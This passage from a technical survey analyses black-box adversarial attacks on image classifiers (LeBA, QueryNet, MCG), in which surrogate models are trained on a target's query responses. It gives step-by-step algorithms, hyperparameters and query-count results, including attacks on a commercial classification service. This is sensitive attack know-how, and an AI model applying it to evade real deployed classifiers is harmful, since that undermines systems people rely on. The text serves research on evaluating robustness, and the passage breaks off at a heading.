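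Yang and colleagues use the surrogate to improve this search in two ways. The attacker is more likely to probe pixel values that have larger components in the surrogate's gradient. The attacker also interrupts the search at intervals to run TIMI, a transfer attack that follows the surrogate's gradient. TIMI carries over momentum from earlier steps and blurs the gradient to approximate attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image at once.

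LeBA then runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends the clean image and records the attack loss and the target's probability for the true class.
2. At the start, and at every 20th iteration after that, the attacker runs ten TIMI steps from the current image and sends the result to the target. The attacker also stores the surrogate's gradient map $M$.
3. In each of the 19 iterations in between, the attacker draws one pixel value with probability proportional to $|M|$, blurs it into a small patch $q$, and sends $x+\epsilon q$. If the loss does not fall, the attacker sends $x-\epsilon q$ as well.
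4. Each image sent in step 3 goes into a buffer, together with the image it came from and the target's probabilities for both.
5. When the buffer holds 24 of these pairs, the attacker updates the surrogate on them and empties the buffer.
6. After a transfer step or a query step, the attacker keeps the new image only if it lowers the target's loss. The attack stops when it succeeds or reaches 10,000 queries.

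SimBA++ leaves out steps 4 and 5. The published pseudocode omits an "= 0" from the condition for a transfer step, so a literal reading would swap the two kinds of iteration. The released script, *run_attack.py*, sets the interval between transfer attacks to 20, which supports the order above.

Training requires no extra queries, because the buffer holds only answers that the attack needed anyway. Step 6 also limits the damage from a bad update. A worse surrogate wastes queries by proposing worse changes, but the attacker still uses the target's loss to decide which changes to keep. The later attack *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses the same check without any training. It tries pixels in an order set by a surrogate and uses the target's answers to reject changes that would weaken the attack.

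### From two answers to one slope

Let $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ be the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to the true class, and let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of their logarithms with respect to the image. If an image $x$ and its probe differ by a small $\Delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log p_T(x+\Delta) - \log p_T(x) \approx g_T^\top \Delta.$$

The attacker knows every term on the left-hand side, which equals $\log(0.76/0.80) \approx -0.051$ in the example above. The right-hand side is the target's unknown gradient measured along one direction, so each pair gives one number about a gradient with 268,203 components. The approximation is reasonable only for small, local changes, which is presumably why the buffer excludes the transfer steps, whose jumps are much larger.

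The attacker can compute the surrogate's version, $g_S^\top\Delta$, without a query. The *backward loss* is the mean squared difference between the two over the $n$ pairs in the buffer:

$$\ell_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(g_S(x_k)^\top\Delta_k - \gamma\,\big[\log p_T(x_k+\Delta_k)-\log p_T(x_k)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The factor $\gamma$ allows for a difference in scale. A surrogate whose gradient pointed exactly the same way as the target's but was three times as long would be just as good for the attack, because only the direction matters there. Yang and colleagues start $\gamma$ at 3 and after each update move it a tenth of the way towards the ratio that the latest buffer shows:

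$$\gamma \leftarrow 0.9\,\gamma + 0.1\,\frac{\sum_k |g_S(x_k)^\top\Delta_k|}{\sum_k |\log p_T(x_k+\Delta_k)-\log p_T(x_k)|}.$$

The choice of $\gamma$ can change the sign of a correction. Suppose the surrogate's gradient predicts a change of −0.10 for the probe that produced −0.051. With $\gamma=1$, the surrogate appears about twice as steep as it should be in that direction, and training flattens it. With $\gamma=3$, the rescaled measurement is −0.154, so the surrogate is too flat in that direction relative to its slopes elsewhere, and training steepens it.

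The simpler *forward loss* compares the surrogate's and target's probabilities at the image before the probe, $\ell_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (p_S(x_k)-p_T(x_k))^2$, much like ordinary training on a target's scores. The full update, which Yang and colleagues call high-order gradient approximation (HOGA), minimises $\ell_B + 0.01\,\ell_F$. The forward loss may also stabilise the scale of the surrogate's gradient. The attacker estimates $\gamma$ from the surrogate's slopes, so if the surrogate's gradient shrank towards zero, $\gamma$ would shrink too and the backward loss would still be low.

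Minimising $\ell_B$ takes a gradient of a gradient. Ordinary training differentiates a network's output with respect to its parameters $\theta$. Here the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate that derivative again. For one pair with error $r = g_S^\top\Delta - \gamma[\log p_T(x+\Delta)-\log p_T(x)]$, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta\, r^2 = 2r\,\nabla_\theta\big(\Delta^\top\nabla_x \log p_S(x;\theta)\big).$$

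The full table of mixed second derivatives would be far too large to store, with a row for every parameter and a column for every pixel value. The attacker doesn't need it, because multiplying the pixel gradient by $\Delta$ gives a single number, which is then differentiated with respect to the parameters. Standard software does this by recording the operations of the first backward pass and running a second backward pass through them.

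If $\log p_S$ were $\theta^\top x$ plus a constant, the surrogate's gradient would be $\theta$, and each pair would correct it only along $\Delta$. In a deep network, the same parameters affect many pixels and many images, so one correction also changes the gradient at other pixels and on other images, which can make it more or less accurate there. LeBA depends on this effect because a buffer of 24 pairs covers at most 24 directions, and only 12 if every first attempt failed and the attacker had to try the opposite direction.

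The probes also cluster where the surrogate's gradient is already large, so LeBA would never centre one on the third pixel of the earlier example, where the surrogates' gradients are zero. Blurring reduces this problem by spreading each probe over neighbouring pixels, and real gradients are rarely exactly zero, but most of the training data still come from pixels to which the surrogate already responds.

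### What the training saved

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and five convolutional networks as targets. On Inception-V3, learning cut the average number of queries by 18%, from 295.7 to 243.8. These averages exclude images on which the attack failed. In their supplement, Yang and colleagues also count each failure as 10,000 queries, because an attacker can't know in advance which images will fail. Each cell below gives the SimBA++ figure, then the LeBA figure.

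| Target | Queries, successes only | Queries, failures included | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 295.7 → 243.8 | 373.3 → 302.3 | 99.2 → 99.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 187.3 → 178.7 | 197.1 → 188.5 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 166.0 → 145.5 | 175.8 → 155.4 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| Inception-V4 | 420.2 → 347.4 | 583.1 → 472.9 | 98.3 → 98.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 555.1 → 514.2 | 951.8 → 836.7 | 95.8 → 96.6 |

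Training the surrogate helped on every target, but the static surrogate accounted for most of the reduction in queries. On Inception-V3, SimBA with blurred probes needed 874.5 queries. With the surrogate static, choosing the probes by its gradient brought that down to 725.2, and adding the transfer steps brought it to 295.7. Training contributed the remaining 8% of the total reduction, close to its share in the hybrid batch attack on an ordinary MNIST target.

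The supplement lists three separate runs of each attack. On four of the targets, every LeBA run beat every SimBA++ run. On ResNet-50 the runs overlap, so LeBA's small gain there could be due to chance. With failures included, its averages on that target were 186.5, 195.4 and 179.8, against 204.3, 192.6 and 194.4 for SimBA++.

Yang and colleagues also switched parts of the update on and off against Inception-V3:

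| Update | Queries, successes only | Queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|
| None (SimBA++) | 295.7 | 373.3 |
| Separate network that corrects the surrogate's gradient | 286.5 | 364.2 |
| Forward loss only | 276.8 | 335.1 |
| Backward loss only | 257.8 | 316.3 |
| Both losses, $\gamma$ fixed at 1 | 250.4 | 338.1 |
| Both losses, $\gamma$ fixed at 3 | 248.3 | 326.4 |
| Both losses, adaptive $\gamma$ (LeBA) | 243.8 | 302.3 |

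The backward loss alone produced about three quarters of LeBA's query savings and the forward loss alone about a third, so matching gradients helped more than matching probabilities. The forward loss still helped, whereas retraining on top-class labels had damaged the CIFAR-10 surrogates in the hybrid batch attack. The separate correcting network saved only nine queries, but it had to learn from scratch, while LeBA adjusts a network that already has useful gradients.

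The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. With failures included, the version with $\gamma$ fixed at 1 averages more queries than the backward loss alone, and slightly more than the forward loss alone. It failed on three more images in a thousand than either, which adds 30 queries to its average.

### Images the surrogate had not seen

LeBA may have saved queries on the first 1,000 images because the surrogate learned something general about the target, or because each image's early probes helped only with later steps on that same image. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues froze the surrogate after the first batch and used it to attack 1,000 new images. This attack differed from SimBA++ only in the surrogate's parameters, and the surrogate had never trained on the target's responses to those images. The comparison is the study's cleanest evidence that a surrogate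 can learn from query feedback.

| Target | Queries, successes only | Saving | Queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 183.0 → 151.3 | 17% | 212.5 → 171.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 110.4 → 97.2 | 12% | 110.4 → 97.2 |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 2% | 98.6 → 96.2 |
| Inception-V4 | 245.1 → 215.9 | 12% | 362.2 → 323.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 325.8 → 290.8 | 11% | 558.0 → 523.8 |

The learned surrogate also helped on new images for four of the five targets. The exception was VGG-16, where the difference of 2.4 queries is smaller than the spread between repeated SimBA++ runs on the first batch and could easily be noise. On the first batch, the surrogate had reduced queries by 12% for VGG-16 and only 5% for ResNet-50, but on the new images the reduction was larger for ResNet-50. The experiments don't establish why, and the supplement doesn't report separate runs for the second batch,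 which would show how much of this is noise.

In the reviews NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer put the average reduction in queries at about 14% and credited most of the attack's strength to the transfer step. The same reviewer thought the setting unrealistic, because learning seemed to require someone who wants to attack something like 1,000 images simultaneously. The algorithm can make its first update after 24 probes on a single image, so it doesn't require many images at once. But an image contributes no pairs if the first transfer step succeeds on it, so the surrogate learns only from images where that step fails.

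A rerun on the first batch gives some indication of how quickly the surrogate improved. With the surrogate frozen in its final state, attacks on Inception-V3 took an average of 230.6 queries, 65.1 fewer than SimBA++. LeBA had already averaged 51.9 fewer queries than SimBA++ while the surrogate was still learning. If the surrogate had improved at a steady rate, that reduction should have been closer to half the final one. Either most of the improvement came early, or updates made during an attack on one image help especially with that image. Yang and colleagues don't break the reductions down by position in the batch, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

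They also measured queries rather than gradients, so it is only an inference that HOGA brought the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's. *RobustBlack* (2024) later measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of many pairs of models, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Taking the same measurement before and after LeBA's updates would test the inference directly.

### When the surrogate is VGG-16

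Yang and colleagues tried three other surrogates against Inception-V3. Learning cut the average number of queries from 288.6 to 231.6 with a ResNet-101 and from 279.6 to 236.3 with a ResNet-50. With a VGG-16, the average barely changed, going from 336.6 to 337.8.

With failures included, the VGG-16 result becomes a modest gain, from 462.2 to 424.8 queries on average. The success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%, or about four fewer failures in 1,000 images. Each failure counts as 10,000 queries, so those four account for the entire difference. The successes-only average has the opposite bias, because it rises when an image moves from failure to a success that takes many queries. So learning didn't reduce the queries needed for a typical attack with this surrogate, though it may have made the attack succeed on a few of the hardest images.

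The reviewer found this range of surrogates too narrow, since three of the four were ResNets. The reviewer also objected that the surrogates and the target had all been trained on ImageNet, whereas someone attacking a system that detects advertisements, for example, would struggle to find a surrogate that close to the target. LeBA's results therefore show how much training helps when the surrogate is already good, and it helped least for the one surrogate that was not a ResNet.

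### Comparison with attacks that do not learn

The Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed 142.3 queries on VGG-16 and succeeded on every image, while LeBA needed 145.5 and failed on 0.1%. LeBA needed fewer queries on the other four targets, most clearly on ResNet-50, with 178.7 against 401.4. But SimBA++ also beat the Square Attack on those four, so learning did not change whether LeBA beat the Square Attack on any target.

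Settings unrelated to learning could matter more than learning did. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of TIMI steps in each transfer attack from 5 to 15, LeBA's average on Inception-V3 fell from 363.1 to 261.7 queries, counting failed attacks. This drop is larger than the 71-query gap between LeBA and SimBA++ on the same count. They report no 15-step run with a static surrogate, so it is unclear how much learning would still add to a better-tuned transfer attack.

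Two years later, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) independently tested LeBA in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*. They trained its surrogate on 1,000 held-out images, froze it and attacked 2,000 others. They replaced some non-standard image preprocessing in LeBA's public code. They reported medians because a few very hard images can dominate a mean. They compared LeBA with their own attack, GFCS, which never changes its surrogate. GFCS takes a fixed-length step along the surrogate's loss gradient and tries the opposite step if the target's loss doesn't improve. If neither works, it uses gradients of random mixtures of the surrogate's class scores.

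| Attack | Surrogate | Median queries, VGG-16 | Median queries, Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA++ | static | 30 | 59 |
| LeBA | trained, then frozen | 8 | 27 |
| GFCS | static | 6 | 18 |

Learning looks much more valuable here than in the original averages. On VGG-16 it cut the median number of queries by almost three quarters, whereas Yang and colleagues found only a 2% reduction in the mean on new images. Both results can be right, because a better surrogate may let the first few steps succeed on many ordinary images, which lowers the median sharply, while a few difficult images keep the mean high. In the original experiment on Inception-V3, LeBA used a fifth of its queries on the 0.6% of images where it failed. The changed preprocessing and different copies of the target networks may also have contributed to the difference.

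GFCS nevertheless had a lower median query count than LeBA on both targets, without any training. But on Inception-V3 it failed on 1.4% of images, against 0.55% for LeBA. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would add 140 queries per image to GFCS's mean and 55 to LeBA's, so an attacker who needs to succeed on every image might still prefer LeBA.

Lord and colleagues found that step size alone explained some earlier differences between attacks. When they made the steps of SimBA-ODS, another static-surrogate attack, ten times longer, its median on VGG-16 fell from 117 queries to 15. Using four static surrogates instead of one cut GFCS's median on Inception-V3 from 18 queries to 9 and its failure rate from 1.4% to 0.6%. LeBA accepts only one surrogate, so this comparison does not show whether training would still help an attacker who starts with four.

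## Retraining several surrogates and choosing among them

LeBA starts from one surrogate that is already good, whereas *QueryNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from three untrained surrogates and trains them only on the target's outputs. The attacker still uses each surrogate's gradient to generate candidate adversarial images, but before each query it also scores every candidate with all the surrogates and sends only the most promising one to the target.

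A surrogate with poor gradients could still be useful for this kind of screening, because its outputs may be close enough to the target's to show which of several finished images would work.

### How a round works

The attack is untargeted and score-based and uses the margin loss. The attacker has a large pool of correctly labelled images (10,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10) and attacks them all in parallel.

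1. The attacker sends every clean image to the target and trains the surrogates to reproduce the scores that come back.
2. For each image that does not yet fool the target, every surrogate supplies one candidate, made with a single fast-gradient-sign step. A random-search method supplies another.
3. Every surrogate computes the attack loss of every candidate. The attacker adds these losses up with weights and sends the target only the candidate with the lowest total.
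4. If the target's loss falls, the candidate replaces the current image.
5. The attacker adds the new answers to the training set, retrains the surrogates on it, updates the weights and starts the next round.

The gradient step is $2\varepsilon$ long, so under the maximum norm it moves each pixel value to the edge of the budget, wherever the value started. Chen and colleagues also tried PGD and other multi-step attacks here and found them less efficient.

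For candidates $x_1, x_2, \dots$ made from one image, the attacker sends number

$$a=\arg\min_i \sum_{j} w_j\,L(f_j(x_i), y),\qquad w_j=\frac{\text{queries from surrogate } j \text{ that lowered the target's loss}}{\text{all queries from surrogate } j}.$$

Suppose surrogate A's candidate has a loss of −2 on A and 1 on B, while B's candidate has a loss of 0.5 on A and −1 on B. With both weights at 1, the totals are −1 and −0.5, so A's candidate goes to the target because its total is lower. If 30% of A's queries in the last round lowered the target's loss and 80% of B's did, the weights become 0.3 and 0.8. The totals are then 0.2 and −0.65, so B's candidate goes instead.

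These weights are used only to choose between finished images, whereas the ensemble weights in BASES blend gradients. In *Accelerate Black-Box Attack with White-Box Prior Knowledge*, Cai, Wang and colleagues choose among the surrogates' gradients at each step, before any image is finished. *Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021) approximates the target with a learned linear combination of structurally different surrogates.

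The weight formula is odd, given the reasoning behind the attack. It measures how well a surrogate *proposes* images, but the attacker uses it to decide how far to trust the surrogate's *predictions*. A surrogate with accurate outputs and poor gradients, the kind that screening should make useful, gets a low weight. If none of its candidates reach the target in a round, its weight is zero, although it can recover later if the other surrogates favour one of its images. The attacker could instead compare each surrogate's predicted loss with the target's answer, which would require no extra queries.

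The random-search candidate comes from a variant of the Square Attack with its own screening step. The variant estimates how steeply the target's loss can change with distance, using earlier query results for the same image. It then redraws its random square up to 50 times, looking for one that could plausibly beat the best image so far.

The same success shares determine how long the attack uses the surrogates. Once random search succeeds more often than the best surrogate, the surrogates stop proposing images and only screen them. Once the plain Square Attack does best, it runs alone and the retraining stops. Against a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the surrogates proposed images for about four rounds, and the Square Attack ran alone after the seventh.

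### Searching for an architecture

Retraining in QueryNet changes the surrogate's architecture as well as its parameters. The method, PC-DARTS, is a form of neural architecture search. It starts from a large network in which each connection mixes several possible operations, such as different kinds of convolution, and treats the proportions of the mix as numbers that gradient descent can adjust. With $\omega$ for the ordinary parameters and $\alpha$ for the architecture, the problem is

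$$\min_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(\omega^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad \omega^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_\omega L_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha).$$

This is another bilevel problem, but here the attacker can solve both levels without further queries because both losses are computed from answers already collected. Chen and colleagues gave the three surrogates different depths (6, 8 and 10 layers on CIFAR-10). They capped the first training run at 1,500 batches and later runs at 100 batches of 128 images, little more than one pass over the original pool.

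Other work supports the idea that a surrogate's architecture matters. Wang et al. (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, copied a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with several model-stealing methods and measured how well PGD examples made on the copies transferred back. With one method, the transfer rate was 57 to 61% for four architectures but only 16% for VGG-16. For all three earlier methods they tested, a ResNet-18 copy transferred better than a copy with the target's own ResNet-34 architecture.

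### Are the two kinds of similarity different?

Chen and colleagues' central claim is that a surrogate can match the target's predictions without matching its gradients, and vice versa. Their measurements are weak evidence for this. During an attack on an MNIST classifier, they tracked how often the surrogates agreed with the target on past queries and how often adversarial images made on the surrogates fooled it. Both rates rose as the target answered more queries. This suggests that retraining improves the surrogates in both respects, but because the rates rose together, they don't show that one kind of similarity can occur without the other.

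The measures have problems too. The measure Chen and colleagues call gradient similarity is actually a transfer rate, and they rescaled it so that its highest value was 1, so readers can't tell how good the surrogates became. The agreement figure covers the queries the surrogates had trained on, so it partly measures fit to the training data.

Attacks that rely on only one kind of similarity provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a surrogate, trained without natural images, whose adversarial examples transferred well even though its accuracy was very low. By contrast, *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2021) trains a general-purpose "Simulator" to imitate unknown targets and uses only its predictions, in place of some real queries. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) trains an image generator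 on the target's answers instead of imitating its outputs. With a quarter of its million queries, the generator performed about as well as the best ordinary surrogate.

Wang et al. take the opposite view, that a more similar copy makes an attack more successful, and their copies transferred 5 to 16 percentage points better than earlier ones. The two positions are compatible if agreement and transfer tend to improve together without one guaranteeing the other. The comparison is also awkward because, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out, research on stealing models and research on attacking them differ in purpose and in how they evaluate a copy.

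Screening also requires the surrogates to predict which images the target will get wrong, which is harder than agreeing with it on average. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that copies fail mainly at learning the target's mistakes, and that their agreement with the target never exceeded the target's own accuracy. This may not carry over to QueryNet, because those mistakes were on unaltered images, while QueryNet trains on perturbed images and full scores and only needs to rank a few candidates. A direct test would send the rejected candidates to the target as well and count how often the surrogates had picked the best one.

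### Results on eleven targets

Chen and colleagues attacked three public models on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two classifiers that Baidu's EasyDL service had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They knew nothing about how the service had built its models. The maximum-norm budgets were about 77 levels out of 255 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. The Euclidean budgets were 3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the average number of queries per success for the Square Attack, then for QueryNet.

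| Target | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WideResNet | 50.2 → 3.9 | 192.0 → 5.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 13.9 → 7.6 | 411.7 → 18.6 |
| MNIST, DenseNet | 46.2 → 5.0 | 184.3 → 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 53.1 → 16.0 | 70.0 → 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 15.6 → 5.0 | 40.4 → 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 56.4 → 28.3 | 106.2 → 24.3 |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 132.1 → 74.7 | 528.7 → 263.5 |
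| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | 82.3 → 47.3 | 630.6 → 196.0 |
| ImageNet, MNASNet | 26.8 → 13.5 | 442.8 → 125.1 |
| EasyDL, MNIST | 3.4 → 2.4 | 31.6 → 21.5 |
| EasyDL, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 → 16.0 | 28.1 → 14.4 |

QueryNet needed fewer queries in every case: 43 to 97% fewer on the public models and 29 to 49% fewer on the commercial ones. The attacks nearly always succeeded, leaving the targets with at most 0.7% accuracy on MNIST, zero on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on ImageNet.

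The average query counts exclude failed attacks, so they understate QueryNet's advantage on some MNIST targets. Under the maximum norm, the Square Attack left the WideResNet with 5.1% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for QueryNet. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become roughly 560 for the Square Attack and 14 for QueryNet.

Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to the target's training data. This holds for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the surrogates learned only from queries, although the attacker had 10,000 labelled images of the same kind. It doesn't hold for ImageNet, where architecture search took too much computation, so they used two DenseNets and a ResNet-50 pretrained on the target's training set. Under the Euclidean norm, the median number of queries on the three ImageNet targets was only three or four, while the mean ranged from 125 to 264.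 The surrogates therefore fooled the target almost at once on half the images but failed on many of the others, which needed a long random search.

On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, QueryNet also beat LeBA, even though LeBA's surrogate was pretrained on the target's data. Under the maximum norm, LeBA averaged 164.2 queries and left the target with 5.1% accuracy, which was worse than the Square Attack. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary 8-bit images, and rounding can erase the tiny changes that LeBA uses as probes. In a separate test on an ImageNet ResNet-50, rounding raised the target's remaining accuracy from 1.1% to 11.9% under LeBA. Under SimBA++, the version of LeBA with a static surrogate, it rose from 4.0% to 29.0%, so training the surrogate still prevented many failures.

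### What each part contributed

The ablation study adds QueryNet's parts one at a time to the Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and measures the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Budget | Square Attack | + three trained surrogates | + improved random search | + architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1,372 | 1,300 | 1,292 | 1,103 |
| 8/255 | 365.6 | 336.0 | 323.5 | 210.0 |
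| 16/255 | 53.1 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 16.0 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 807.5 | 778.6 | 762.0 | 554.2 |
| Euclidean, 3 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 9.5 |

Architecture search appears to matter most, especially at the smaller perturbation budget. It accounts for 73% of the total saving at 8/255 and about half at 16/255. But the search also changes the surrogates from two DenseNets and a ResNet-50 to networks of 6 to 10 layers built from PC-DARTS components, which may simply suit 32 by 32 images better. Running the attack with one fixed PC-DARTS architecture would show how much the search itself adds.

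The effects of retraining and screening are harder to separate, because the surrogates' proposals, the screening and the retraining all first appear together in the second column of figures. No run froze the surrogates after their initial training on clean images, and none sent a randomly chosen candidate instead of the best-scoring one. At 8/255 the three together saved 8% of the queries, so neither retraining nor screening can have helped much at that budget with the standard architectures, unless one offset harm from the other. Either could still help much more with the searched architectures.

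Using several surrogates added surprisingly little. In a separate set of five runs at 16/255, QueryNet averaged 16.9 queries with one surrogate, 14.6 with three and 13.3 with five. Under the Euclidean norm it averaged 12.7 with one and 7.6 with five. In both cases, one surrogate achieved more than 90% of the reduction in queries that five achieved relative to the Square Attack. With one surrogate, QueryNet still used it to choose between the surrogate's own candidate and the one from random search.

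### Computation and the size of the pool

Training extra surrogates takes much more computing time. Going from one surrogate to five raised the total from 0.8 to 8.9 GPU-hours under the maximum norm, and from 1.1 to 15.7 under the Euclidean norm. With three surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took between 3.9 and 7.2 GPU-hours, depending on the target. Simulator needs more than 72 GPU-hours of training before its first query. The code that Chen and colleagues released calls for four GPUs with at least 10 GB of memory each.

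On ImageNet, QueryNet without architecture search took 1.1 GPU-hours to attack 1,000 images, while the Square Attack took 2.3. The Square Attack runs no surrogates, so it must spend most of its time running the target. Someone attacking a remote service wouldn't do that computation, so QueryNet would probably be slower for them than the Square Attack.

QueryNet advances all the images together, so it never attacks an image with untrained surrogates. By the first attack query, the surrogates have already trained on the target's scores for the whole pool. Collecting those scores takes one query per image, which the published averages seem to omit, since some of the medians are exactly one. QueryNet also borrows the Square Attack's first step, a pattern of random vertical stripes. On the GDAS target under the maximum norm, the Square Attack's own median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled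 the target on at least half of the images.

QueryNet's surrogates mostly speed up the early rounds of the attack. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) retested QueryNet on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255. After 100 queries per image, the target's accuracy was 13.5% under QueryNet and 39.4% under the Square Attack. After 2,500 queries, both attacks had reduced it to below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute QueryNet's strength to its large pool of test images.

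The number of queries per image also understates the size of the attack, because every surrogate learns from the answers for the whole pool of images. An average of 9.5 queries per image on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet comes to about 91,000 in all. An attacker with ten images would have only ten answers to train three networks on before the first round. The ablations vary the budget and the number of surrogates but not the size of the pool, so they don't show how many images the attack needs before untrained surrogates become useful.

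## Fine-tuning a surrogate to guide a perturbation generator

QueryNet relies on thousands of images because its surrogates usually start untrained. An attacker who already has some models can do most of the training before the first query and leave only a small correction for the attack. *Meta-learning* suits this because it trains a network on many small tasks so that a few more steps will adapt it to a new one. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to prepare a network that produces perturbations, the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG). Ma and colleagues use it to prepare their Simulator, which stands in for the target and answers some of the queries.

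### Preparing the generator

MCG's generator, with parameters $\varphi$, takes a clean image $x$ and a random vector $z$ and returns a perturbation $\delta = G_\varphi(z;x)$. Different random vectors give different perturbations for the same image. The attacker first trains the generator to imitate perturbations that PGD produced on a surrogate.

Meta-training comes next. Each task is to fool the surrogate on one image. The attacker takes a batch of 16 images, makes a copy of the generator for each, and trains each copy for four steps to lower the surrogate's margin loss on its own image. If $\varphi_i$ are the parameters of copy $i$ after those steps, the shared generator moves towards their average:

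$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi_i - \varphi).$$

This procedure is called Reptile. With a single plain gradient step per copy, it would be the same as ordinary training on the average loss. It differs when each copy takes more steps, because the later ones start from parameters already adapted to that copy's own image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses Reptile similarly, but to learn a starting perturbation instead of a generator.

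Meta-training uses many images but only one surrogate per dataset, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. It doesn't query any target model, so the attacker can reuse the generator against any number of targets.

### Why the generator needs a surrogate

During the attack, the attacker would like to adapt the generator to a new image by lowering the target's loss. As in the general bilevel problem, gradient descent would need the target's input gradient, which queries don't return, and trial and error works only for a small number of parameters. CG-Attack, from *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), uses the same type of generator and adapts it by trial and error. It keeps most of the generator as trained on a surrogate and uses queries to adjust the rest.

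MCG instead substitutes a surrogate's gradient for the target's, after tuning the surrogate on the target's earlier answers. Let $f_\theta$ be the surrogate, and let $x_j$ and $x_j+\delta_j$ be the clean and adversarial versions of images from earlier attacks. For each new image, the attacker approximately solves three problems in turn:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \sum_j \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta_j), f_T(x_j+\delta_j)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_j), f_T(x_j)\big)\Big],$$

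$$\varphi' = \arg\min_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_z\, L\big(f_{\theta'}(x+G_\varphi(z;x)), y\big),$$

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_T(x+\delta), y\big), \quad\text{starting from } \delta = G_{\varphi'}(z;x).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the surrogate's class probabilities match the target's. The attacker uses the target's answers to tune the surrogate and again in the final search, which is an ordinary query attack such as the Square Attack. The generator receives information about the target only through the tuned surrogate, so tuning helps only if imitating the target's outputs also improves the surrogate's gradients.

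The tuning is much gentler than the retraining that damaged Suya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. It uses the target's scores instead of its top class, and it pairs every adversarial image with a clean one, so perturbed images can't outnumber natural ones. It also changes only the surrogate's last three layers. This protects what the surrogate has already learned, but it limits the new pixel gradients to combinations of the directions that the frozen layers supply.

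Most of the training data are by-products of earlier attacks. The exception is the current clean image, which the attacker also sends to the target before tuning. The published query counts seem to omit this query, since many medians are exactly one.

### Query savings

Yin and colleagues tested MCG with six query attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on validation images from ten ImageNet classes. They capped the perturbation's maximum norm at 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on ImageNet, and allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell below gives the average number of queries per successful attack, first for the Square Attack alone and then with MCG.

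| Target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-110 | 227.3 → 39.7 | 504.7 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 260.3 → 47.6 | 624.8 → 133.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 342.0 → 57.9 | 827.2 → 141.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-110 | 165.5 → 29.6 | 400.1 → 55.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72.8 → 31.7 | 1,097.7 → 797.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 82.6 → 24.8 | 1,112.7 → 784.4 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 136.1 → 59.9 | 1,678.7 → 1,148.9 |
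| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 210.8 → 123.8 | 1,789.0 → 1,455.2 |

The Square Attack succeeded on at least 99% of images without MCG and 99.7% with it, so failures barely affect the comparison. MCG cut queries by about 80% on CIFAR-10, but by only 19 to 32% in targeted attacks on ImageNet. In the untargeted attacks, the median with MCG was one query on seven of the eight targets, so the generator's first perturbation fooled each of those seven on at least half of the images.

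Zheng and colleagues later ranked MCG first among the 16 score-based attacks in *BlackboxBench*, with P-RGF, which leaves its surrogate unchanged, close behind. The MCG paper and *BlackboxBench* share a corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, so the ranking isn't fully independent.

All eight targets in the table are convolutional networks, like the surrogates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Danger Zone* that CDMA, another attack based on a trained generator, did worse on targets whose architecture differed from its surrogate's. To avoid this, they trained their own generator on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

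### How much the tuning adds

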